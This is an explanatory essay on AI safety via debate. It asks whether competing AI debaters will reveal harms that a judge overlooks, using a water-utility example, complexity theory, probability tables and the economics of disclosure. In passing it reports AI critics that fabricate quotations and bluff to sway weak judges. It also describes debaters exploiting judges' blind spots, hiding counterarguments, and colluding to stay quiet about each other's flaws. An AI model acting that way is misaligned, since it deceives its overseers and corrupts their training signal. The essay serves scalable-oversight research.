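# Whether an opposing AI debater will find harms that neither side was trained to seek

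## The debate game and three ways a harm can go unmentioned

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a judge who knows less than either, which may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides who wins. Developers use the verdicts to train both systems to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute have since taken it up.

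The judge decides using the question, the debaters' statements and prior knowledge. If an answer has a harmful consequence that neither debater mentions and the judge does not think of, that harm does not affect the verdict. Nobody trains the debaters to look for particular harms. Supporters of the method expect debaters to look for them because winning is rewarded, but how far the reward has this effect is an open question.

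### Why judge an argument instead of an answer

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. On easy tasks, such as labelling an image, a person can show the system what to do. On harder tasks, such as a robot backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise success, so developers can train the system on human ratings of its attempts. Debate is meant for still harder tasks, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for any human rater to notice.

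Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), gives two examples of such tasks: rating a move by AlphaGo, the company's Go program, and checking a legal contract of several thousand pages. An expert lawyer would need a very long time to verify the contract, but if a second AI points to a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, a person can check those lines quickly. Debate depends on flaws being easier to check than to find. *AI safety via debate* (Amodei and Irving, 2018), OpenAI's plain-language announcement of the proposal, compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

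Bad verdicts do lasting damage because they become training data. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which human judges decide which system is right and developers reward the systems accordingly. A judge who keeps approving answers with a hidden flaw trains the system to produce more of them.

### How a debate runs

In the 2018 version, two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, receive the same question. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and picks the winner, and may be instructed, for example, to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

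Once training is over, the developers can skip the debate and use the system's answer directly. Users may therefore never see a debate, so any protection the method gives has to come from the debates held in training.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a flaw that, in OpenAI's retelling, "had not occurred to us". Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer believes it can change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure, because a judge who had forgotten about passports would have felt sure after hearing "Bali".

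The debate leaves out many relevant facts. Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Hawaii is both warm and inside the United States. Irving and colleagues mention these facts to make the point that a debate omits them deliberately. The debaters follow a single line of argument, and one who switches to Hawaii halfway through has conceded and should lose. There is a formal argument that a single line can be enough if both sides play well. But debate was not designed to list every consequence, and a harm off the chosen line goes unmentioned even if both debaters know about it.

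The proposal addresses harmful answers directly in one place. Suppose Bob's answer is a document too long for the judge to read, and acting on it would have bad consequences. Irving and colleagues expect Alice to warn the judge while most of the document stays hidden, if their broader claims about the safety of debate hold.

### Self-play, and the generator and critic form

Developers usually train debaters by self-play, in which one model plays both sides and learns from the results. Self-play has produced very strong programs for Go and chess. Irving and colleagues want the two sides evenly matched, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using the same network for both roles is an easy way to match them, and it gives each side an opponent that improves as it does. However, because Bob is the same network as Alice with different instructions, he lacks the separate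 training that a second expert would have.

In a common form of AI debate, a generator proposes an answer and a critic argues against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model this way on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice, the generator, writes a solution. Bob, the critic, reads it and writes a critique. A weaker model, which the training never updates, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of votes she wins, and Bob receives 1 − r, so a six-to-two vote for Alice gives her 0.75 and him 0.25. Each player reasons in private before writing. Roughly half of every training batch teaches the model to play Alice, and the other half to play Bob. The researchers also set a limit of between 50 and 150 words on Bob's critique, because in early trials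 without one he won almost every debate by writing at great length.

Bob's instructions are to find the "single, outcome-changing error" in the solution, explain it clearly and ignore minor issues. They don't list errors to check for. One version of the prompt also included instructions to act as an honest broker and confirm a solution when it was correct. Bob often did so early in training, but the reward eventually overrode this instruction. By the end, he rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a Bob prompted to make the strongest possible case against Alice.

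This is one experiment on mathematics, but it suggests that developers have to reward a broad search for harms, because asking for it in a prompt is not enough. They could tell the judge to favour debaters who bring up harms from a list, such as long-term health effects. But the list can only contain what its author thought of, and debate is supposed to help with consequences that people would not have thought of.

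### A water utility chooses a coating

In an invented case, a water utility must choose between two chemical coatings, A and B, to line its old pipes. Alice argues for A and Bob for B. The judge is the utility's operations manager, who is not a chemist.

The manager does not know three facts. Coating A breaks down after eight years and releases lead into the water. With either coating, staff will drop a monthly corrosion test because a lined pipe seems not to need it, but the test also catches other contaminants. Coating B reacts with a compound in the local water to form a harmful substance, and nobody has studied the reaction.

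The lead is a decisive harm, meaning one that would change the judge's verdict if it were stated and understood. The manager leans towards A but would drop it on hearing about the lead. The lead is also a delayed harm, meaning one that appears only long after the judge has decided. Alice receives her reward on the day of the verdict and keeps it whatever happens eight years later, so a delayed harm can affect her reward only if somebody predicts it during the debate. This is partly an advantage of the method, because a convincing prediction makes Alice lose immediately, whereas developers who waited for the outcome would wait eight years.

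Dropping the monthly test is a common harm, one that follows from both answers under debate. It might make more people ill than the lead does, but it gives the manager no reason to prefer one coating to the other, so it is not decisive in a choice between A and B.

Suppose both debaters know that staff will drop the test. Bob gains nothing by mentioning it, because Alice will reply that B has the same effect, so he uses his few words on points that separate the coatings. The first way a harm can go unmentioned, then, is that a debater knows of it but gains nothing by raising it, which involves no deceit. Under the 2018 rules, Bob could have chosen a better answer, "use B and keep the monthly test", and turned the omission to his advantage, but he may not think of that. Buhl and colleagues worry about deliberate concealment, where a model holds back good counterarguments to keep humans from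 learning of them, even though using them would earn reward.

In the lead example, Bob has every incentive to find the harm, because pointing it out would win him the debate immediately. Suppose one published paper describes how the binder in Coating A ages, and another reports that the coating's pigment contains lead. A debater could predict the release of lead by combining the two papers, but neither debater does. The search may take too much computation, training may never have led the model to try this kind of argument, or both debaters may overlook the same connection because they are the same network.

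The unstudied reaction is different again, because no amount of reasoning about the existing literature would reveal it. Somebody would have to run the experiment. Shah and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. Their ideal is informed oversight, in which the overseer knows everything that the AI knew when it produced an output. If an AI proposes a plan with harmful side effects, the overseer can ask about them, and the AI must either admit them or decide to hide them. But if an AI designs a new compound that turns out to be destructive in a way the AI didn't know about, it has nothing to admit or hide. Shah and colleagues class such cases as mistakes, which need other remedies, and cite a post by johnswentworth (2022), *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*.

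Shah and colleagues base their distinction on what the AI knew, so the lead would also count as a mistake if neither debater had worked it out. For debate, it makes sense to separate the lead from the reaction as well, because a better search could find the lead but not the reaction. The boundary between knowing and failing to find is also less sharp than the example suggests. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to include habits of judgment that a system learned in training but cannot put into words. A model that took in both papers during training but never connected them is arguably a borderline case.

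The manager cannot tell from the transcript which of the three cases has occurred, because the transcript doesn't mention the harm in any of them. But the cases need different remedies. Changing what wins debates might reveal the dropped test, and more computation or different training might reveal the lead, but finding the reaction requires a laboratory.

### When a debater raises the harm and the judge gets it wrong

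Now suppose Bob does find the lead and says so. Alice answers that the eight-year figure comes from tests in hot climates, the manager believes her, and the utility buys Coating A. The public suffers the same harm even though Bob found the lead, because the manager judged the debate wrongly. Irving and colleagues also foresaw this problem. They discuss belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes, and they leave it to experiments to determine whether human judges are good enough.

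In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological topics, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. The improvement is encouraging, but more than two in five still chose wrongly. Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. The study doesn't show whether debaters search well, because the researchers gave each debater its position.

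Judges can also believe in a harm that does not exist. Kenton and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with a deliberately weakened judge, which had to answer without step-by-step reasoning and in fewer than fifty words. The critic began to bluff, and it easily swayed the judge by making up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. With a manager like that, Bob does as well by inventing a corrosion study as by finding a real one, and with much less work.

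Poor judging can weaken the search for harms, since a debater has little reason to look for real ones if invented ones win just as often. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to verify instead of testimony to summarise.

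## Why competition is expected to bring harms out

Supporters of debate expect debaters to look for harms because of the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues make this claim central to their proposal but treat it as an empirical matter, so it could hold for some kinds of question and fail for others.

When the question is whether to adopt a plan, the lie that matters most is that the plan has no serious drawbacks. Alice has to answer every drawback Bob might name to defend that lie, so he needs only one she can't explain away. He can ignore the rest of her case, so even if she gives ten good reasons for Coating A, he can talk only about the lead. Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered, but Irving and colleagues want one exposed flaw to be enough to win.

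If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope for a further result about equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. Suppose Alice often recommends plans with hidden flaws. Bob would win more if he learned to look for those flaws, so the pair is not yet in equilibrium. Once he has learned, Alice would win more if she checked her plans before proposing them. Irving and colleagues hope that at equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can while "trying to uncover details or counterarguments the other agent missed". This is the main reason to think debaters would search for harms nobody told them to seek.

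The rules of the 2018 version also let debaters choose their own side, so a debater that discovers the lead beforehand can recommend Coating B. Because both debaters start out unskilled in self-play, the task gets harder at a manageable pace.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that an opponent brings out what a lone adviser would leave out. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. One debater defended the right answer to a question about the story and the other defended a wrong one. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates. When they instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, they chose correctly in 74% of 96 sessions. In about half of the sessions they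 got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

The search was easy in this experiment, though, because everything relevant was in a story of about 28,000 characters, which a debater could read in well under an hour. And when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over a single adviser (78% against 80%), partly because the model kept repeating quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent's points.

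### What the passport example shows

The holiday debate over Alaska and Bali illustrates the incentive. In a simpler version, the judge can correctly compare any two destinations once somebody names them. Two statements are then enough to find the best destination in the world. If Alice names any other place, Bob can name a better one and win, so she has to open with the best one. The judge hears of at most two destinations, although Alice had to consider all of them to choose her opening.

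The passport matters because the real judge can't compare destinations that well and has forgotten about it. Alice remembers it and is about to lose, so she has a strong reason to bring up the delay, and Bob then has a strong reason to answer her. Each reply tests the one before it, and the judge only needs to understand the last point, which neither debater can answer.

But Alice already knew how long a passport takes. If neither debater had known, the judge would have sent the traveller to Bali and Bob would have collected the reward, even though both debaters had played as well as they could. The example supports the claim that a debater will state a decisive flaw it knows about, but gives no evidence that it will discover one.

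### "There is an x such that for all y"

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the argument, in which a computer procedure H replaces the human judge. H runs quickly and makes no mistakes about what it reads. It takes the question q, Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y, and it returns 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. Alice has a winning answer when this formula is true:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

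In words, there is an x such that for every y, the judge sides with Alice. In the holiday example, x is a destination and y is any objection or rival destination. The formula is true if Alice can name a destination for which the judge sides with her whatever Bob says.

The second debater contributes the "for all y." A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to solve, which computer scientists group into a class called P. A judge with one adviser can also handle questions whose answers are quick to check, a class called NP. A sudoku, for example, may take hours to solve but only a minute to check. But one adviser can't easily prove that something does not exist, such as an objection to the plan. With Bob as an opponent, the judge can see whether he manages to produce one.

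Every further round adds another "there is" or "for all". The theorem states that if the number of rounds can grow as a polynomial in the size of the question, then for any problem in a class called PSPACE, there is a quick judge under whom optimal play by both debaters gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one such problem.

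Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are among the first trillion or so numbers, and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves is also wrong. Bob points to that half, Alice divides it again, and after about forty divisions a single number remains. By checking whether that number is prime, the judge can tell who was right after following only one line of argument through the whole calculation.

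### What the theorem takes for granted

Bob has to know which half is wrong each of the forty times he points to one, and the first time, this in effect means knowing how many primes there are in a range of half a trillion numbers. He can know this in the proof because Irving and colleagues allow the debaters unlimited computing power. They acknowledge this assumption, along with the assumption that judges don't err, and they call the whole comparison with complexity classes an analogy.

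The formula's "for all y" contains the same assumption. It covers every possible reply, but the result of a real debate depends on which replies Bob finds. One possible y is "the binder breaks down after eight years and the pigment contains lead", so Coating A is not a winning answer under the formula. It can still win every real debate if nobody puts the two papers together. The theorem therefore assumes that the search succeeds, and establishes how much a weak judge could verify in that case.

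"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels that the debaters chose, if they had committed to their digits in advance. However, before each move the programs tried out 10,000 continuations and could check how the judge would respond, and few questions about delayed harms allow a search like that.

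In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier theory on this point, writing that the existence of a winning strategy "does not imply that the winning strategy can be found". They study debaters who don't know the judge's standard and have to learn it from verdicts. In some cases they construct, opposing debaters can never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Nobody knows how common such cases are in practice. The researchers also suspect that an AI's advantage over people will consist largely of facts it has learned, and less of raw computation. That fits the coating example, where Bob needs to know about binders and pigments.

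Later protocols require less of the debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time, though it covers a narrower class of problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, go further by replacing the assumption of a perfect reply with an explicit probability of catching a flaw.

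In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers support it, and she puts the share at two thirds. If most papers don't support it, then at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is at least a quarter of those she counts in her favour (1/6 divided by 2/3). Bob can expose this without reading the whole literature. If he randomly picks one of the papers she counts in her favour, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. With eight independent attempts his chance is about 90%, and with sixteen it is about 99%.

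This works only for arguments that a few errors would not overturn. If Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false claim would reverse the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too fragile, and if he is right, she loses.

Claims of safety are often fragile, meaning that one false supporting statement is enough to defeat the conclusion. "Coating A causes no serious harm" might break down into a hundred statements, each ruling out one kind of harm. If one of them is false, Bob has a one in a hundred chance of picking it at random. He can also choose only among the statements that Alice makes, and she may never mention how the binder ages. The protocol is therefore real progress on flaws in a stated argument, but it helps much less with a harm that nobody has thought to rule out.

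### When an omission does no damage

A short transcript can still come from a thorough search. Buhl and colleagues describe an ideal but impractical procedure that would write out every argument and counterargument and have a judge assess every branch. A debate should reach the same verdict by following one branch. They compare it to a single game of Go, which is good evidence of which player is stronger even though the players make only a tiny fraction of the possible moves. The comparison works because strong players consider many moves that they don't make, and debaters likewise need to consider many more arguments than they can state.

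An omission is therefore harmless when mentioning the point would not have changed the verdict. Bob may not mention that Coating A smells for a week because he knows Alice can answer that flushing the pipes removes the smell. If the lead has already defeated Coating A, a second defect adds nothing. Other harms are too small to affect the choice. By this standard, it is also harmless to omit a harm that both options share, such as dropping the monthly test, even though that harm matters to the people who drink the water.

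Small harms can add up, however. Five defects might together justify rejecting Coating A even though none would alone, but a debate that follows one line of argument might address only one defect. Irving and colleagues suggest that Bob state his overall assessment and let Alice challenge any part of it. They expect this to work when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, and they are unsure about other cases.

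Debates can also be too short. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models a debate in which each side reveals one true fact per round. If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, an honest debater can reveal all of them and the judge reaches the right answer. If there is even one more relevant fact than rounds, the judge's final belief can be as wrong as possible. The paper's example is a claim that is true only if several conditions all hold. The honest side has to demonstrate all of them, while the other side only has to avoid helping. A claim that a coating is free of serious harms has this structure.

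An omission can do harm even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has several ways to win and can choose among them by what else they lead the judge to believe. Bob might deserve to win the coating debate, and win it with true statements, yet leave the manager too confident about Coating B's manufacturer. In the protocol they analyse, a slant too small to affect the outcome of any round can convey a good deal of information over many rounds. An omission that is harmless for one verdict may therefore still matter, because the manager may rely on the same transcript for other decisions.

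### The argument as a list of premises

For competition to protect the public from a harm like the lead, all of the following have to be true.

1. There is a decisive harm.
2. A debater can find the harm at reasonable cost.
3. Training has made the debater look for harms of this kind.
4. The two debaters do not both miss it for the same reason.
5. Stating the harm improves the debater's chance of winning.
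6. The judge believes the point and gives it enough weight.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) gives its strongest argument for the premise that a debater gains by stating a harm. In a zero-sum game, whatever damages Alice's answer benefits Bob, and the passport example is convincing. The exceptions are mainly harms that both answers share.

The premises about finding the harm have much less support, because the theorem assumes them. Some flaws may be too hard to locate, including those in obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know are flawed without being able to say where. Training may never have led the model to try the right kind of argument. Two copies of one network may also share a blind spot. If Alice proposes Coating A in good faith, she has already missed the lead, so the protection depends on how often Bob finds the harms that Alice misses. He probably finds those less often than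 he finds harms in general.

Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could also undo the gains from training. Both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out flaws because there are few left to practise on, and then lose for a while to a debater that has gone back to lying. Training against a pool of earlier opponents only sometimes prevents this.

Kenton and colleagues report that when Alice's solution was flawed, getting the judge to recognise and adopt the true solution appeared considerably harder to learn than pointing out a mistake or exploiting the judge's blind spots. They expect debate training to produce debaters that exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions. This was in mathematics, where a true solution can at least be checked. The judge can check less of a prediction about pipes eight years from now, so the problem may well be worse there.

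The argument can fail fairly often even if each premise is usually true. If a decisive harm exists and each of the other five premises holds 90% of the time, given that the ones before it hold, the harm changes the verdict only 59% of the time.

### What a judge can infer from silence

In practice, the manager has to decide how reassuring a transcript is when nobody in it mentions a serious harm. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model would learn nothing from the omission, because that judge weighs the facts presented and ignores how the debaters selected them. A more sophisticated judge would consider that Bob wanted to win and named no serious harm, even though naming one would have won him the debate.

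Michael and colleagues think their judges benefited from reasoning of this kind. Single advisers quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters combined. The researchers suggest this is probably because a lone adviser's claims have little credibility without quotations, while a claim in a debate becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it. They caution that a judge may have to insist on positive proof when debaters are weak, and that the lack of a refutation can start to count as proof only as debaters improve.

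A short calculation makes the dependence on skill explicit. Let p be the chance of a decisive harm before the debate, and let m be the mention probability, the chance that at least one debater states the harm if it is real. Assume for now that debaters never allege a harm that isn't real. After a debate in which nobody mentions one, the chance that it exists anyway is

p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + 1 − p)

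Suppose 100 of 1,000 coatings have a decisive harm, so that p = 0.10. If m = 0.9, debaters expose 90 of the harmful coatings and raise no objection to the other ten or to the 900 safe ones. Ten of the 910 coatings that pass without an objection are then harmful, or about 1.1%, compared with 10% before the debate. If m = 0.3, debaters miss 70 harmful coatings, and 70 of the 970 that pass is about 7.2%. The transcript for a coating that passes could be identical in both cases, so a manager who assumes m = 0.9 when the true value is 0.3 will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than six.

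The human debates give some idea of how m can fall short even when skilled people debate a short text. In 46% of the debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence. This figure isn't a value for m, because it covers only the wrong verdicts, about 25 in all. In a quarter of those, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other's opening statement, so a debater's silence about a point in that statement means very little.

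Using one value of m for all harms is also too simple. Suppose that half of the 100 harmful coatings have an immediate harm, which debaters mention 95% of the time, and the other half have a delayed harm, which they mention 25% of the time. On average, the debaters miss 2.5 of the immediate harms and 37.5 of the delayed ones. When the debaters mention no harm, the overall risk is only about 4.3%, but nearly 94% of the remaining harms are delayed.

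Debaters also raise false alarms, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did when its judge was weak. Let f be the chance that somebody alleges a decisive harm when there is none. The chance of harm after silence becomes

p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

and the chance of harm after an allegation, before the judge has examined it, is

pm / (pm + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.10 as before, the results are as follows.

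| Mention probability m | False-alarm probability f | Chance of harm after silence | Chance of harm after an allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.1% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 7.2% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 8.9% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 10% | 10% |

A moderate rate of false alarms makes allegations much less reliable, though it barely changes what a judge can infer from silence. Even with m = 0.9, two out of three allegations are false when f = 0.2, because safe coatings are so much more common than harmful ones. A judge who can check allegations may discard most of the false ones, but one who can't will either reject many safe coatings or learn to ignore warnings, including the one about lead. When debaters allege harm equally often whether or not it exists, as in the last row, the manager learns nothing from the debate about whether a coating is harmful.

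## Harms that neither debater gains by raising

Opposing debaters have a reason to state a harm only if it makes one answer look worse than the other. A harm common to both answers, such as the water utility dropping its monthly test, doesn't do that when the judge only ranks the two coatings.

Suppose each debater has room for one last statement. Each can use it to mention a merit that the other coating lacks, such as a longer guarantee, which raises that debater's chance of winning by five percentage points. Mentioning the dropped test doesn't change either debater's chance of winning. If both make the same choice, Alice wins 60% of the time.

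| Alice's last statement | Bob's last statement | Alice wins | Bob wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit of A | Merit of B | 60% | 40% |
| Merit of A | Dropped test | 65% | 35% |
| Dropped test | Merit of B | 55% | 45% |
| Dropped test | Dropped test | 60% | 40% |

Whatever Bob does, Alice is five points better off praising her coating, and the same is true for Bob. The only equilibrium is therefore the first row, where neither debater mentions the test. They can reach it without an agreement. Their silence harms the people who drink the water but not the debaters as a pair, whose chances of winning add up to 100% in every row.

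Most harms are worse under one answer than the other, but a debater gains only from the difference. If dropping the test made 1,000 people ill under Coating A and 990 under Coating B, raising this would help Bob about as much as raising a defect that made ten people ill under A and none under B. He might well prefer to raise the small defect because it is easier to explain.

### When "do neither" is an allowed answer

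Now suppose the manager scores several options out of ten, before and after hearing about the test.

| Option | Score if nobody mentions the test | Score once somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| Coating A | 9 | 3 |
| Coating B | 8 | 2 |
| Neither coating | 5 | 5 |
| Coating A, and keep the test | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Coating A beats Coating B by one point in both columns, so neither debater mentions the test if those are the only choices. If "neither" is also an allowed answer, Bob can defend it, mention the test and win five to three. Alice can do better still by opening with the last option, which costs slightly more but isn't open to any objection about the test.

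Debaters can do this under the 2018 rules, but not in experiments where researchers assign the positions, as Michael et al. and Carro et al. did.

The option of arguing for "neither" brings out only harms large enough to make doing nothing the better choice. If dropping the test had lowered Coating A's score by three points instead of six, Coating A would still have scored six against five, and Bob would have gained nothing by mentioning the harm. A harm that small comes out only if a debater thinks of the amended plan. If the staff also intend to stop testing the old pipes, "neither" has the same harm as the coatings.

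A cautious judge may also choose "neither" too often, because any new coating has some risk that nobody has studied. Irving and colleagues discuss a similar problem with debaters who plead ignorance. They want the judge to reward the plea only if the debater successfully argues that ignorance is justified, since debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything. They add that developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but might not notice when a debater should have pleaded ignorance and its opponent couldn't win by pointing that out. Similarly, a utility would notice that it never buys a coating long before it noticed that it should have rejected one.

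The generator and critic form does something similar by asking about one answer at a time. If the question is whether Coating A is acceptable, the dropped test is a reason to vote no, and Alice can't reply that B has the same effect, because B isn't under discussion. The manager then needs a standard for what counts as acceptable, which serves the same purpose as the score for "neither" in the table. A harm too small to push A below the standard still won't affect the vote.

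### Paying a critic for any sound objection

Developers could instead reward debaters for raising objections. Suppose a debater who states a sound objection to the opponent's answer takes ten points from the opponent, even if the objection applies equally to both answers. If Alice praises Coating A and Bob mentions the test, he now gets 45 points instead of 35, which is more than the 40 he would get for praising Coating B. Alice has the same incentive. When both mention the test, the transfers cancel and the rewards return to 60 and 40, but the manager is better informed.

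This works less well if Bob also has an objection that applies only to Coating A. That objection gets him the ten points and also improves his position in the ranking, so he uses it first and mentions the test only if he has room left. He also gets the same number of points for a trivial objection, such as the week-long smell, as for a serious one. Developers could base the points on severity, but then the manager has to judge severity, and a critic can win with spurious objections if the judge can't recognise them.

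It matters that the ten points come from the opponent, because if developers added them, the game would no longer be zero-sum and both debaters could gain by cooperating. Alice could leave a trivial mistake in her answer for Bob to find, and he could do the same for her. In another example, both debaters are rewarded when both answers seem good, so each has a motive to keep quiet about flaws in the other's answer. Kovařík and Carey describe this arrangement as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Irving and colleagues reject a bonus for joint honesty for a similar reason. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could collect the bonus by telling lies that are consistent with each other.

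### Rivals who disclose and rivals who keep quiet

Economists have studied similar incentives among sellers, lobbyists and lawyers. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the conventional view that competition among interested parties brings out all relevant information. They assume the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but can't pass off an invented one.

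A suspicious buyer can sometimes get the facts from a single seller. If the buyer knows that binders age, asks how long this one lasts and gets no answer, the buyer assumes the worst, so a seller whose binder is better than that gains by answering. This requires a buyer who knows what to ask about and understands what the seller wants. When several parties compete to inform a decision-maker, their interests may be so opposed that any fact that would change the decision helps one of them, who then states it. Milgrom and Roberts find that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. Without such opposition, competition is generally not enough for a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

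The debaters in a zero-sum debate are directly opposed, but only about the verdict. Neither Alice nor Bob cares whether the manager hears about the dropped test, so the result protects the choice between A and B but doesn't ensure that the manager learns everything worth knowing. The result also assumes that information is verifiable, which fits delayed harms poorly because the manager can't check them in advance.

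Competitors can also keep quiet about a cost that matters a lot to the customer. Over the life of a home printer, the ink may cost ten times as much as the printer itself, yet in one survey only 3% of owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain how customers can remain unaware of such costs even when firms compete and can advertise for free. They assume that some customers are myopic, meaning they don't think about the extra cost unless somebody shows it to them.

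Their example is a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Myopic guests also spend $20 on extras such as parking and telephone calls, which cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival could charge $100, include the extras and warn guests about the other hotel's charges. But a guest who understands the warning can take the $80 room and avoid the extras at an inconvenience worth $10. The guest stays with the first hotel because the total of $90 is still less than the rival's price. The warning helps the guest but brings the rival no business, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing".

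The hotel can charge $20 for the extras and sell them only to myopic guests, or charge $10, the most that informed guests will pay, and sell them to everyone. Hiding the charge is therefore more profitable if more than half of the guests are myopic. If customers can't avoid a charge, the only equilibrium is for firms to hide it, as long as some customers remain unaware of it.

The curse doesn't apply to an ordinary flaw in Coating A, because in a zero-sum debate Bob gains whatever Alice loses, whereas two hotels can both lose when a guest learns something. But the curse can return if the judge repairs the answers. Suppose Coating A scores nine and Coating B seven, and A has a flaw that would lower its score by four points. A yearly flush would fix the flaw and lower the score by only one. If Bob points out the flaw and the manager judges A as Alice proposed it, A falls to five and Bob wins.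 If the manager instead adds the yearly flush, A scores eight and Alice wins. Bob then loses whether or not he mentions the flaw, so he has no reason to look for it. The 2018 rule that a debater who changes its answer has conceded would prevent this, but a sensible manager may not want to reject a good coating over a flaw that is easy to fix.

The assumption of myopia carries over more directly, since the manager hasn't thought of the monthly test or the binder. Some customers become less myopic with experience, and in an extension of the model they choose a firm once and then meet the same charge repeatedly. With the hotel's numbers and ten such occasions, firms can keep hiding the charge if more than 62.5% of customers are myopic and those customers learn after the eighth. If they learn after the fifth, firms can't, even if every customer is myopic. A manager would learn about delayed harms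 much more slowly, because the first lesson comes after eight years.

### Rivals who have to search first

The argument about disclosure concerns people who already have the facts. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask how an employer can motivate people to find the facts when their pay depends only on the decision. A neutral investigator is hard to motivate this way because evidence for one side cancels out evidence for the other.

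Suppose the manager will buy Coating A on evidence for A alone, buy Coating B on evidence for B alone, and otherwise leave the pipes as they are. A search for evidence for either coating succeeds half the time, so an investigator who searches for only one changes the decision half the time. One who searches for both has a one-in-four chance of finding evidence only for A and the same chance of finding it only for B, so the decision again changes half the time. The second search takes effort without making a change more likely, so no bonus for a change can make it worthwhile. Paying a bonus when the pipes stay as they are doesn't help either, because the investigator can earn it by not searching.

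Suppose the utility hires two advocates and pays each a bonus when the decision goes their way. If both search, each has a one-in-four chance of being the only one to find something. An advocate who doesn't search never gets paid. A bonus of slightly more than four times the cost of a search is therefore enough to make both search.

This is a good reason to expect two opposed debaters to search harder than one adviser told to be balanced, and debate training also bases rewards on the decision. But an advocate will look for evidence only if it favours a side, so neither advocate earns anything by discovering that the staff will drop the test. The employer in the example can also raise the bonus until the search is worthwhile, whereas a debater's reward is limited to winning the debate.

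*Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends this work to contracts in which pay can depend on both the information provided and the decision. It concludes that partisan agents are cheaper to hire than impartial ones. This is encouraging for the idea of paying opposed critics for sound objections, provided the payer can recognise useful information.

### Facts that matter only together

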